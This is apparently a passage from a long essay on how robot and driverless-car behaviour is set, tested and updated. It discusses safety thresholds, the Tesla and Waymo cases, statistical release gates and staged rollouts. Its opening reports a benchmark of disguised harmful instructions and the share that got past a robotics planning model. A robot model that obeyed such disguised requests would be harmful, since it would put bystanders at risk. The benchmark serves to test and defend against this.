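DeepMind has since added two benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, judges whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, dates from November 2026 and consists of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it is open source.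 *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the instructions and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. More than one in six disguised requests therefore got past Gemini Robotics ER 2, so anyone who can talk to a robot that uses it has some power to override the robot's rules.

Another weakness of written rules, in systems built like Google's, is that they control what a robot does better than how it moves. ER 2 plans the task, and a separate vision-language-action model controls the movement. A rule can stop ER 2 from having a robot give hot coffee to a child, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near. But how widely the arm swings while carrying a carton still depends mostly on the second model, which learned its movements from data.

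### One number for every car

Driverless cars need criteria that a computer can check many times a second. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set of these, came from Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems to carmakers. Its researchers point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others can't prevent them from hitting it. They therefore tried to put a driver's legal duty of care into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

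$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

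Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car then travels 10.25 m before braking and reaches 21 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be about 40 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22 m.

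The table shows the effects of this choice. The lane capacity is for a steady line of cars 5 m long at exactly the minimum gap. The last column is for when the worst case happens and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because its brakes are worn.

| Assumed braking of rear car | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour | Speed at impact if it manages only 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,590 | no collision |
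| 5 m/s² | 29.4 m | about 2,100 | 34 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | about 2,670 | 44 km/h |

Mathematics can't settle which assumed braking rate is right. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats this rate as a fixed parameter, unlike speed, which changes from moment to moment. Researchers have checked the distance rules formally, as in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), but such a proof holds only if the cars behave as the parameters assume. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the required response as braking at the maximum *comfortable* rate, so a company that expects its passengers to tolerate harder braking can justify a shorter gap.

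In 2022 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists what developers of self-driving cars have to make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not set the values, so two companies could both follow it while one kept a gap of 40 m and the other 22 m.

A threshold is much easier to review than a learned policy, because anyone who knows the formula and the number can work out the result. But passengers and other drivers normally don't know the number, and the operator's engineers can change it. Human drivers each choose their own gap and make their own mistakes, whereas in a fleet of 4,000 cars using this formula, changing the number from 4 to 6 would allow every car to follow 18 m closer after the next update.

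### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software an update that allowed their cars to roll through some stop signs. Tesla later listed the conditions for this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The driver had to have the function switched on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

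Elon Musk defended the function by saying "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function. Many human drivers do the same at an empty junction.

NHTSA objected that entering the junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision. The conditions don't fully address this risk, because they depend on what the software detects. A full stop is most useful when the software initially misses a cyclist, but in that case it would have treated the conditions as met and kept rolling.

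Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, its notice to owners, describes the recall as proactive, but Tesla decided on it on 20 January 2022, after meeting NHTSA on 10 and 19 January. A software update then disabled the rolling-stop function on 53,822 cars. The wider disagreement continued in 2023, when Tesla recalled the software again after NHTSA's tests found "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" (Michigan Public, 2023).

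Central control made it easy for Tesla to introduce the function with one update and remove it with another. Drivers could switch it on or off, but only because Tesla had decided to let them, and people crossing the road had no say in whether it was introduced or removed.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be known for excessive politeness. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the cars were changing lanes in tunnels and pulling away faster at junctions. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

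Ludwick's example is a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too. The Mobileye researchers made much the same argument in 2017, saying that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers, blocks traffic and limits how far a company can expand.

The truck case is easy to defend because the car has to break one rule or the other. Other incidents are harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they issued no citation because there was no driver to cite (6abc's *Waymo driverless car pulled over in northern California for making illegal U-turn* (2025)). Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it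 on a crossing. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, argues that Waymo is eroding the safety case that justified driverless cars.

Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, and Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents. The reporting doesn't show that the assertive settings caused the U-turn, which may have been an ordinary mistake. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the assertive settings because it covers years of driving, much of it before the change. It would be more useful to compare crashes and near misses on the same streets before and after the change. Waymo has the data for this, but it is mostly unavailable to outsiders.

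### Who should have a say

Of the groups that could decide, operators know the most. They hold the recordings, can test a change in simulation, and see the side effects of both caution and boldness. A regulator that only counted crashes might never notice that timid cars were blocking buses. But operators also profit from speed and growth while other people carry part of the risk. Ludwick justified assertive driving partly on commercial grounds, saying Waymo needed it to expand. He may well be right that it also helps traffic, but Waymo shouldn't be the only one to check that claim, because it has a commercial interest in the result.

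Regulators can act for people who have no contract with the operator, and they can hold competing firms to one standard. Without a shared standard, a company that keeps a 40 m gap may lose passengers to one that keeps 22 m. The strongest argument against giving regulators more control is that they are slow and depend on what companies tell them. Nearly fifteen months passed between the first rolling-stop update and Tesla's January meetings with NHTSA. A number fixed in a regulation could also stay in force after the brakes and sensors that justified it have been replaced. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand the operator's numbers and the evidence behind them, but the case for leaving the choice entirely to the operator is weaker.

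Customers know their own sites. A shop manager knows that children run down one aisle after school, and a factory manager knows which scratches matter. For tidiness, speed and breakages, where the consequences fall mostly on the customer, the customer's standard should usually apply. But customers can also choose risks for other people, as Tesla drivers did when they kept the rolling stop switched on. Giving customers choices also makes testing harder, because ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, and no one will test a fleet in all of them.

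Bystanders, such as the shopper beside a robot or the pedestrian on a crossing, bear risk without having agreed to it and get few of the direct benefits, which is a strong reason to consult them. But they disagree with one another, and even one person can hold conflicting views. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident whom Bindley interviewed, doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when the street is empty. Local consultation may also favour organised opponents over the people a safer car would have protected, who will never know that they would have benefited.

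The public has limited ways to object to how deployed robots behave. In early 2023, San Francisco's city agencies sent protest letters about robotaxi expansion to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The companies called the letters a standard part of the process, Fortune (2023) reported. The letters concerned where and how many cars could run. A later update can change how closely those cars pass a pedestrian without a new application for the agencies to protest. An operator could publish the few parameters that affect bystanders most, such as minimum distances and the conditions for breaking a traffic rule, before changing them. The disclosure could be short, since Tesla described its seven conditions for a rolling stop in about a page.

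## Testing a new version before release

AgiBot's published procedure has no test between the learner and the robots. An operator that wants to add one has to check both that a new version is good enough and that it has not become worse in situations the old version handled safely, because a version can easily pass the first check and fail the second.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a version has an unknown chance *p* of a harmful failure in any one episode, such as crushing a person's fingers. The chance of *n* episodes in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given *p* makes a clean record less than 5% likely, that *p* is probably too high. The highest rate that remains plausible therefore solves

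$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its result is a 95% upper confidence bound. The last column of the table is based on the pace of AgiBot's 16 robots, which produced 1,604 episodes in eight hours.

| Episodes without a harmful failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 9 minutes |
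| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 hours |

Even at a rate of one harmful failure per 10,000 episodes, these 16 robots would have one about every 50 hours. A single failure during the test raises the number of episodes needed from 30,000 to about 47,000.

All those episodes have to come from one fixed version. AgiBot's learner replaces the policy every 50 training steps. If each version lasted ten minutes, the fleet would finish about 33 episodes with it, and even if all of them succeeded, the operator could conclude only that the failure rate was below about 9%. A larger fleet would collect episodes much faster. The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* produced 9,834 episodes in one day, so a fleet of that size could complete 30,000 in just over three days if the operator froze the version. The learner could keep training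 while the release waited.

Published success rates are much weaker evidence than they look. The 98.3% success rate for phone packing after that run comes from 118 successes in 120 trials, so at the same level of confidence, the true failure rate could be just above 5%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many test episodes their scores are based on, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the rise from 0.88 to 0.95.

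The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials on one robot often aren't. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one phone-charging policy, trained on human corrections from eight robots, succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on another of the same model. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Because the 120 trials covered only two robots, an operator with a thousand robots would learn more from one trial on each of 120 machines.

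### Better on average, worse in places

Suppose the old version succeeds in 90 of 100 test cases and the new one in 95. The new version may have fixed nine of the ten old failures and broken four cases that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such broken cases *negative flips*. The *negative flip rate* is their share of all test cases:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

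Here it is 4%. If all four cases involve a customer reaching into the shelf beside the robot, the operator should not release the version, even though its average is better.

Yan and colleagues measured flips in networks that classify images. Two networks of the same design, differing only in their random starting values, each classified 78.3% of the images correctly but differed on 10.4%. If the changes split evenly, swapping one network for the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a modern one caused new errors on about 3%.

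A trainer can reduce the flip rate. Yan and colleagues did so by adding a training term that pulls the new network's output towards the old one's, especially where the old one was right. For two versions of the same design, the flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. That looks like a good trade for a robot that works near people. But only the trainer can make this trade, and a trainer judged on average success has no reason to make it.

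Counting flips is harder with robots, because the same policy can succeed and then fail from the same starting position. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every case, testing it twice will show an apparent negative flip in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1), so testers have to repeat cases. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes a system that reruns a case twice when a policy seems to have lost it, before counting the loss. To be accepted, a new candidate must succeed on at least four of five instances of a task and beat the current policy. A policy with a true success rate of 60% would get at least four out of five about a third of the time. That may be acceptable in research, where a wrong decision does little harm.

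Revising ordinary code can also break tasks that used to work. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), a language model writes and revises programs for a robot. The researchers replayed a saved program for setting a mug in place, once with a stopping check in the revised code and once without it. The two runs were identical for 51 commands, but only the run without the check succeeded. The researchers could trace this fault to a single check, which nobody could do with 300 million changed network weights. Scores on the selected tests had improved despite the fault. The instructions for revisions now require tests of earlier successes that a change might affect, as well as of the failures it is meant to fix.

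### A rule for deciding

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the decision into a rule. The user picks a minimum performance and an acceptable chance of error, δ, often 5%. When the minimum is the old version's performance, the rule is:

$$\text{release only if}\quad \text{LB}_{1-\delta}(\text{new}) \;\ge\; \text{performance of old}$$

LB is the lower confidence bound, the worst performance still plausible given the tests. If there is too little test data to raise that bound above the old version's level, the old version stays in use.

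The rule can reject a new version that did better in testing than the old one. With 95 successes in 100 trials, the 95% lower bound is 89.8%, so the new version narrowly fails against an old one that succeeds 90% of the time. With 96 successes, the bound is 91.1% and it passes. This treats the old version's 90% as known, which is reasonable if the figure comes from months of work but not if it comes from only 100 trials. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring the lower bound on the difference, new minus old, to be above zero. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the 2015 form of the rule to driving, with the current policy's estimated performance as the threshold.

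Choosing among many candidates can make the rule fail. A learner that saves a version every 50 steps soon has hundreds. Suppose an operator tests 20 versions 100 times each, and all of them have a true success rate of 90%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will score 95 or more, and the operator would want to release that one. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to find a single candidate and the rest to test it once.

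The chance of releasing at least one bad version also grows with the number of releases. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper's upper bound on this chance over *k* rounds from 2δ to *k*δ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. An operator that wants to keep the total risk within 5% over 100 releases has to set δ at 0.05% for each. Although this δ is 100 times smaller, the clean-record test needs only about two and a half times as many trials (7.6/p instead of 3/p). Having to run a full set of trials for every release is a heavier burden than this increase.

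In this literature, "safe" means only that performance is unlikely to fall below the chosen level. If performance is measured by success rate, a version can pass even if it swings cartons closer to shoppers' heads. An operator would need to apply the rule separately to near misses, contact force and results at each site. Requiring a version to pass every test doesn't increase the chance of releasing one that is worse on some measure, because it would still have to pass the test for that measure. But it makes operators more likely to reject a good version by chance, which is probably why they will be tempted to use the average result instead.

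### Comparing two versions with few trials

Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time. Manipulation research typically uses 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). That is far too few for most updates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

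A release test with 120 trials per version would catch a severe drop in performance, but it would often miss a drop of eight percentage points. In phone packing with eight robots, the updated policy succeeded in 85 of 120 trials, down from 95. A difference of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if the two policies were equally good. With four robots, successes fell to 61 of 120, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

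With an ordinary statistical test, checking the results repeatedly and stopping once the answer looks clear makes false alarms more likely. Ten checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that allows for repeated checking. The tester fixes the error rate and a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP then shows after each pair of trials whether there is enough evidence to decide. When one towel-folding policy succeeded 56% of the time and another 92%, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each rather than the planned 50. When the success rates were closer, at 68% and 76% in a task that involved putting a carrot on a plate, it reached no decision after 100 trials of each. If those were the true rates, the tester would need to allow about 500 trials per policy to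 get a confident answer.

Partial credit gets more information out of each trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a method, N-SCORE, that works like a series of bets on the new version. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

The two scores *r* lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is the share of the stake placed on that bet, which the method adjusts from earlier results. With ξ at 0.5, a trial in which the new version succeeds and the old one fails multiplies the stake by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and declare the new version better, with a false-alarm rate of at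 most 5%. With ξ held at 0.5, eight trials in a row in which only the new version succeeds would be enough. In tests on existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test.

Both methods compare averages, so neither is a test for rare harm. A few hundred trials might reveal a difference of ten percentage points in success, but no analysis of them would reveal a rise in finger-crushing from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, because most likely no fingers would be crushed during the trials. Partial credit could make harm even harder to detect if the scoring sheet gives points for finished steps but deducts none for collisions along the way.

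### Replay, simulation and silent running

Operators would like to learn about a new version without risking anything, and the cheapest source is the logs they already have. Thomas and colleagues estimate how a new policy would have done from episodes that an old one produced. They weight the result *R* of each episode by how much more likely the new policy would have been to make the same movements:

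$$\hat\rho = R \times \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The most cautious version of the method could approve improvements after 900 recorded attempts on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%.

The method works poorly for long robot tasks. A four-minute tea episode has about 240 blocks of movement. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to make each recorded block, the episode gets a weight of 11; if it is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.09. A few episodes then dominate the estimate. The probabilities in the formula are also hard to get from policies that refine movements from noise, like AgiBot's. And if the new policy makes movements that the old one never made, the estimate comes out too low. Underestimating success is cautious, but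 underestimating injuries makes the new policy look safer than it is, since the logs contain no injuries from movements that no robot has yet tried.

A simpler kind of replay feeds recorded camera images to the new version and compares the movements it chooses with the recorded ones. This is a good way to rerun every known incident overnight, but the images don't change in response to the new version's choices. If the new version would have gripped the pitcher further to the left, the next image still shows the old grip, so the comparison becomes less informative with every second after the movements first differ.

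Simulation responds to the robot's actions and can run thousands of episodes in parallel. It ranks policies fairly well. In *X2Real* (2026), simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 (the maximum is 1) on general handling tasks, which fell to 0.74 with three precision tasks included. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) replaces hand-built physics with a simulator learned from data. This simulator's scores also tracked which policies were better, though they were slightly too high.

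*MANIGUARD* (2026) provides the most important result for a release gate. It compared three policies in four matched settings, running each policy for 30 episodes per setting in simulation and another 30 on a real arm. Task success in simulation correlated strongly with success on the real arm (0.91), but the rates of safety violations barely correlated (0.09). The same kinds of accident did occur in both. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real arm. Simulation can therefore show an operator what might go wrong, but this experiment doesn't support using it to estimate how often. The sample is small, and a better simulator might do better. Until somebody shows that one does, an operator shouldn't count simulated episodes towards the 30,000.

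*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests why success might carry over from simulation to real hardware better than safety: a policy can still place objects accurately while exceeding force limits that it respected in simulation. The program that decides whether a simulated episode succeeded can also introduce errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found faults in several benchmarks' checkers and reports that fixing them left the policies' rankings unchanged but altered the gaps between them, with the errors concentrated in a few tasks. A release gate that requires a gain of, say, two percentage points depends on those gaps.

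Operators can combine real and simulated tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes running a small number of cases both in reality and in simulation, then using the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results. If 10,000 simulated episodes give 97% success, and simulated success was four points higher than real success in the paired cases, the corrected estimate is 93%. The paired cases have to be representative, and the method reduces the number of real trials needed only if simulated and real outcomes are correlated. In *MANIGUARD*, they were not correlated for safety violations.

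In silent running, which Tesla has called "shadow mode", the new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while the old version stays in control. This tests the new version on current conditions in real shops and streets, which old logs and simulators can't provide. It works well for checking whether the new version detects a pedestrian sooner, or would have braked when the old one didn't. For manipulation it has the same weakness as replay, because the world responds only to the old version's actions. It also needs enough computing power to run two policies at once, which may be easy where the policy runs on central servers, as it did for the 96 robots, and hard where it runs on a small onboard computer.

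Only a party that holds the logs, the simulator and the trained policy can use these tools. In a single-company arrangement, that party is the operator, which also chooses the test cases and benefits when the new version passes. A customer could still run trials on its own robots, but with 20 or 30 trials it would detect only a very large regression.

### Whether evidence survives an update

If every version needed 30,000 new episodes, fast updating and strong evidence would be incompatible. Counting some of the evidence from earlier versions would resolve this, and people have debated that approach longest for driverless cars.

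*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, contains the classic calculation of how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before these cars went on sale.

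Fleets have since grown. If each of Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drove 150 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months, but the software would change during that time. A version that lasted six weeks would cover about 25 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 11 times the human rate.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher at City, University of London, and his colleagues have worked on *conservative Bayesian inference*, an approach that needs less testing. Bayesian methods combine test results with an assessor's prior beliefs, and critics object that the assessor can choose convenient ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues ask the assessor for only a limited statement of belief, then assume the least favourable set of beliefs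 that fits it.

Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 90% confident, before any testing, that the harmful failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable way to fill in the other 10% is to put it all just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After *n* clean episodes, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

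With 90% prior confidence, this reaches 95% at about 8,300 episodes instead of 30,000. With 50% prior confidence, it takes nearly 33,000, which is more than with no prior. The saving comes entirely from the 90% figure, so its validity depends on what justifies that figure.

The natural justification for an updated robot is the old version's record. *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) combines that record with the assessor's confidence that the new version is an improvement. In a simple worst-case calculation, an operator who is 95% confident that the old version met the limit, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, can be sure of only 85% confidence in the new one (0.95 + 0.90 − 1). If the operator is 99% confident that each version is no worse than the one before, ten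 updates in a row reduce 95% confidence to 85%, and fifty reduce it to 45%. New trials can restore confidence, but a fleet that updates daily would lose it faster than trials could restore it.

Waymo's public crash record takes the simplest approach, combining results from many software versions. It shows 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025. An earlier journal analysis by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which also combined versions, found 85% fewer over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025.

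There is a good case for pooling crash records across versions. Serious crashes are so rare that a count for a single version would mean almost nothing. Successive versions share sensors, most of their training data and much of their code, so their records are surely relevant to one another. Old versions' share of the total miles also shrinks quickly while a fleet is growing: about two-fifths of the 96 million miles came from the last five months. A long record over many updates is also evidence of whether the company's way of testing and releasing software usually works, which a one-version test can't measure.

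The argument against pooling crash data across versions is that the version on the road today always has the least evidence behind it. Suppose earlier versions had 38 serious crashes in 190 million miles, and a new version has six in its first 10 million, three times the old rate. The pooled rate rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 per 10 million miles. Counted separately, the new version would be expected to have two crashes at the old rate, and six or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Pooling also assumes that an update changes behaviour only slightly, but negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) show that a similar network with similar average performance can fail in different situations.

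Pooled data are therefore good evidence about an operator but poor evidence about its latest update. A strong record could justify a shorter test for a routine update, as in the 8,300-episode example, but not for one that changes the sensors, the training method or the gate, because the record then comes from a different process. An operator could make its pooled figures far more useful by publishing miles and crashes for each version.

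## Releasing an update to many robots, and the failures they share

An update that has passed its tests can still fail during delivery to the robots, or in situations the tests did not cover. Operators therefore release it in steps and try to keep each step reversible.

### The steps of a release

Companies differ in the details, but a careful release goes roughly like this:

1. The operator signs the update. A secret key produces a code that depends on every bit of the file, and each robot checks the code with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved this exact file. It doesn't prove that the file is any good.
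2. The robot downloads the file into spare storage while the old version keeps running, and checks the signature.
3. The robot checks compatibility. For example, the new policy may need a certain gripper, camera or version of the motor software.
4. The robot waits until it is safely stopped, then switches. A taxi can do this when parked at its depot. A humanoid should be sitting or docked with nothing in its hands, because it may fall over if its control program pauses.
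5. The new version runs a health check. If a camera doesn't respond or movements arrive too late, the robot restarts from the old copy.
6. The operator watches the first robots for a while, then sends the update to more of them. This is a *staged release*.
7. If a serious fault appears, the operator orders a *rollback*, which returns the robots to an earlier version.

The health check can detect a dead camera within seconds, but not whether the robot now swings cartons closer to people's heads. Only step 6 can reveal that change, provided somebody is counting near misses.

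Some robots don't need to download updates because their policy runs on central servers, as it did for all 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Replacing the policy on the servers changes the robots' behaviour almost at once, so the operator has to make sure that the change doesn't reach a robot halfway through closing a box. A movement command computed just before a robot's control process crashed could also arrive after the restart, when the arm is in a different position. Yu and colleagues' system labels every message with the process that requested it and discards these outdated commands.

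Most fleets run several versions at once, even when the operator wants only one. Some robots are in the middle of a job, switched off or out of range, and some have older hardware that needs its own version. If the robots have been sold, their owners may postpone an installation. A staged release creates two versions on purpose. The operator therefore has to record which version each robot was running and when, to tell whether the new one is worse. It also has to test old and new versions together if the robots share doorways or hand things to each other.

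### Why going back can fail

Restoring the old policy is easy if nothing else has changed, but nobody may have tested it with parts that were changed after it was replaced. For example, an operator of driverless cars may have released a new map format along with the new policy. If the old policy can't read the new map, the operator has to restore the old map too, which removes the road closures added since. A technician may also have fitted a new gripper that the old policy has never used, or a warehouse may have changed the program that sends the robots their orders.

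An attacker could send robots an old version with a known vulnerability, and its signature would still be valid. Many devices therefore refuse to install anything older than their current version, which also blocks legitimate rollbacks. The operator can get around this by signing the old policy again under a new version number, but must fix the vulnerability first.

Even a successful rollback brings back any faults the update had fixed. It also leaves the learner unchanged, with episodes from the faulty version still in its buffer. If attendants marked that version's near misses as successes, training on them may produce the same habit in the next update. The operator has to find those episodes by their version number and relabel or remove them.

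### What a small first stage achieves

The harm from a faulty update is easy to estimate. The expected number of harmful events per day is

$$E = f\,N\,r\,q$$

where *f* is the share of the fleet that has the update, *N* is the number of robots, *r* is the number of risky encounters per robot per day, and *q* is the chance that the update causes a failure in such an encounter. Take a fleet of 3,000 robots, each of which has a person reach across its path twice a day, and an update that mishandles one such encounter in 1,000. Released to everyone, it causes six events a day. Suppose the operator wants to see three events before it concludes that something is wrong, and then needs a week to investigate and stop the update:

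| Share updated | Events per day | Average time until three events | Further events during the week's delay | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 50 days | 0.42 | about 3.4 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 5 days | 4.2 | about 7 |
| 100% | 6 | half a day | 42 | 45 |

Staging reduces the number of events that happen between noticing a fault and stopping the update. It doesn't reduce the three events the operator has to see first, whatever the size of the stage. An operator that needs a week of meetings to stop an update therefore gains a great deal from staging, while one that could stop it within minutes would gain much less.

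Few operators would keep an update at 1% of the fleet for 50 days. If the stage lasts a week, there is about a 66% chance that it passes without an event. Adding a second week at 10% cuts the chance of seeing no events in either week to about 1%, so widening the release in steps would very likely catch this fault. A fault ten times rarer would still have a 63% chance of causing no events in those two weeks, but it would cause about 220 a year once the whole fleet had the update.

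These figures assume that the old version never failed in this way. If it failed once in 1,000 encounters and the new version fails twice in 1,000, a 1% stage should produce 0.84 failures a week instead of 0.42, a difference too small to detect in a week.

Delaying a good update also allows failures that it would have prevented. Suppose the update removes a fault that causes failures at the rate in the table. If it stays on 1% of the fleet for 50 days, the other 2,970 robots would have about 297 of these failures. An urgent safety fix should therefore be released faster than a change that makes the robots quicker, although the fix can have faults of its own.

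Which robots get an update first matters as much as how many. The first stage should include a few robots from each kind of site, because a trial on thirty robots in one tidy warehouse would reveal little about how the update will work in a shop full of children. Even a well-chosen first stage will not reveal a fault that appears only when hundreds of robots need help at once.

### Why shared failures are different

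Robots that share a policy or a central service can have a *correlated failure*, in which the same fault appears in many of them. People often make more mistakes than robots do, but one driver's lapse doesn't make 3,000 other drivers lapse at the same moment.

If 3,000 drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a road on a given day, an average of three will do so each day. If they fail independently, more than ten should do so on the same day only about once in nine years. Suppose instead that 3,000 cars either all work or all stop, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping. The average is still three a day, but on a typical day none stop, and about once in three years all 3,000 do. A city with a few tow trucks can cope with a few blockages a day, but not with 3,000 at once.

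Real fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures (0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together), the variance of the daily number of failures *X* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = N p(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

With N = 3,000 robots and a failure probability of p = 0.001 for each, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 1.7 if failures are independent. A pairwise correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 9.6, because each robot's failure is correlated with those of 2,999 others.

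Human drivers' errors are partly correlated too. Ice makes many drivers skid on the same morning, and a power cut jams junctions even when every driver is human. But people respond in different ways. At a dark traffic light, one driver waits, another waves people through, and a third turns round. A shared policy removes this variety, but it also makes repair easier because one update can correct every car, which nobody can do for human drivers.

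### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote attendant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for a reply.

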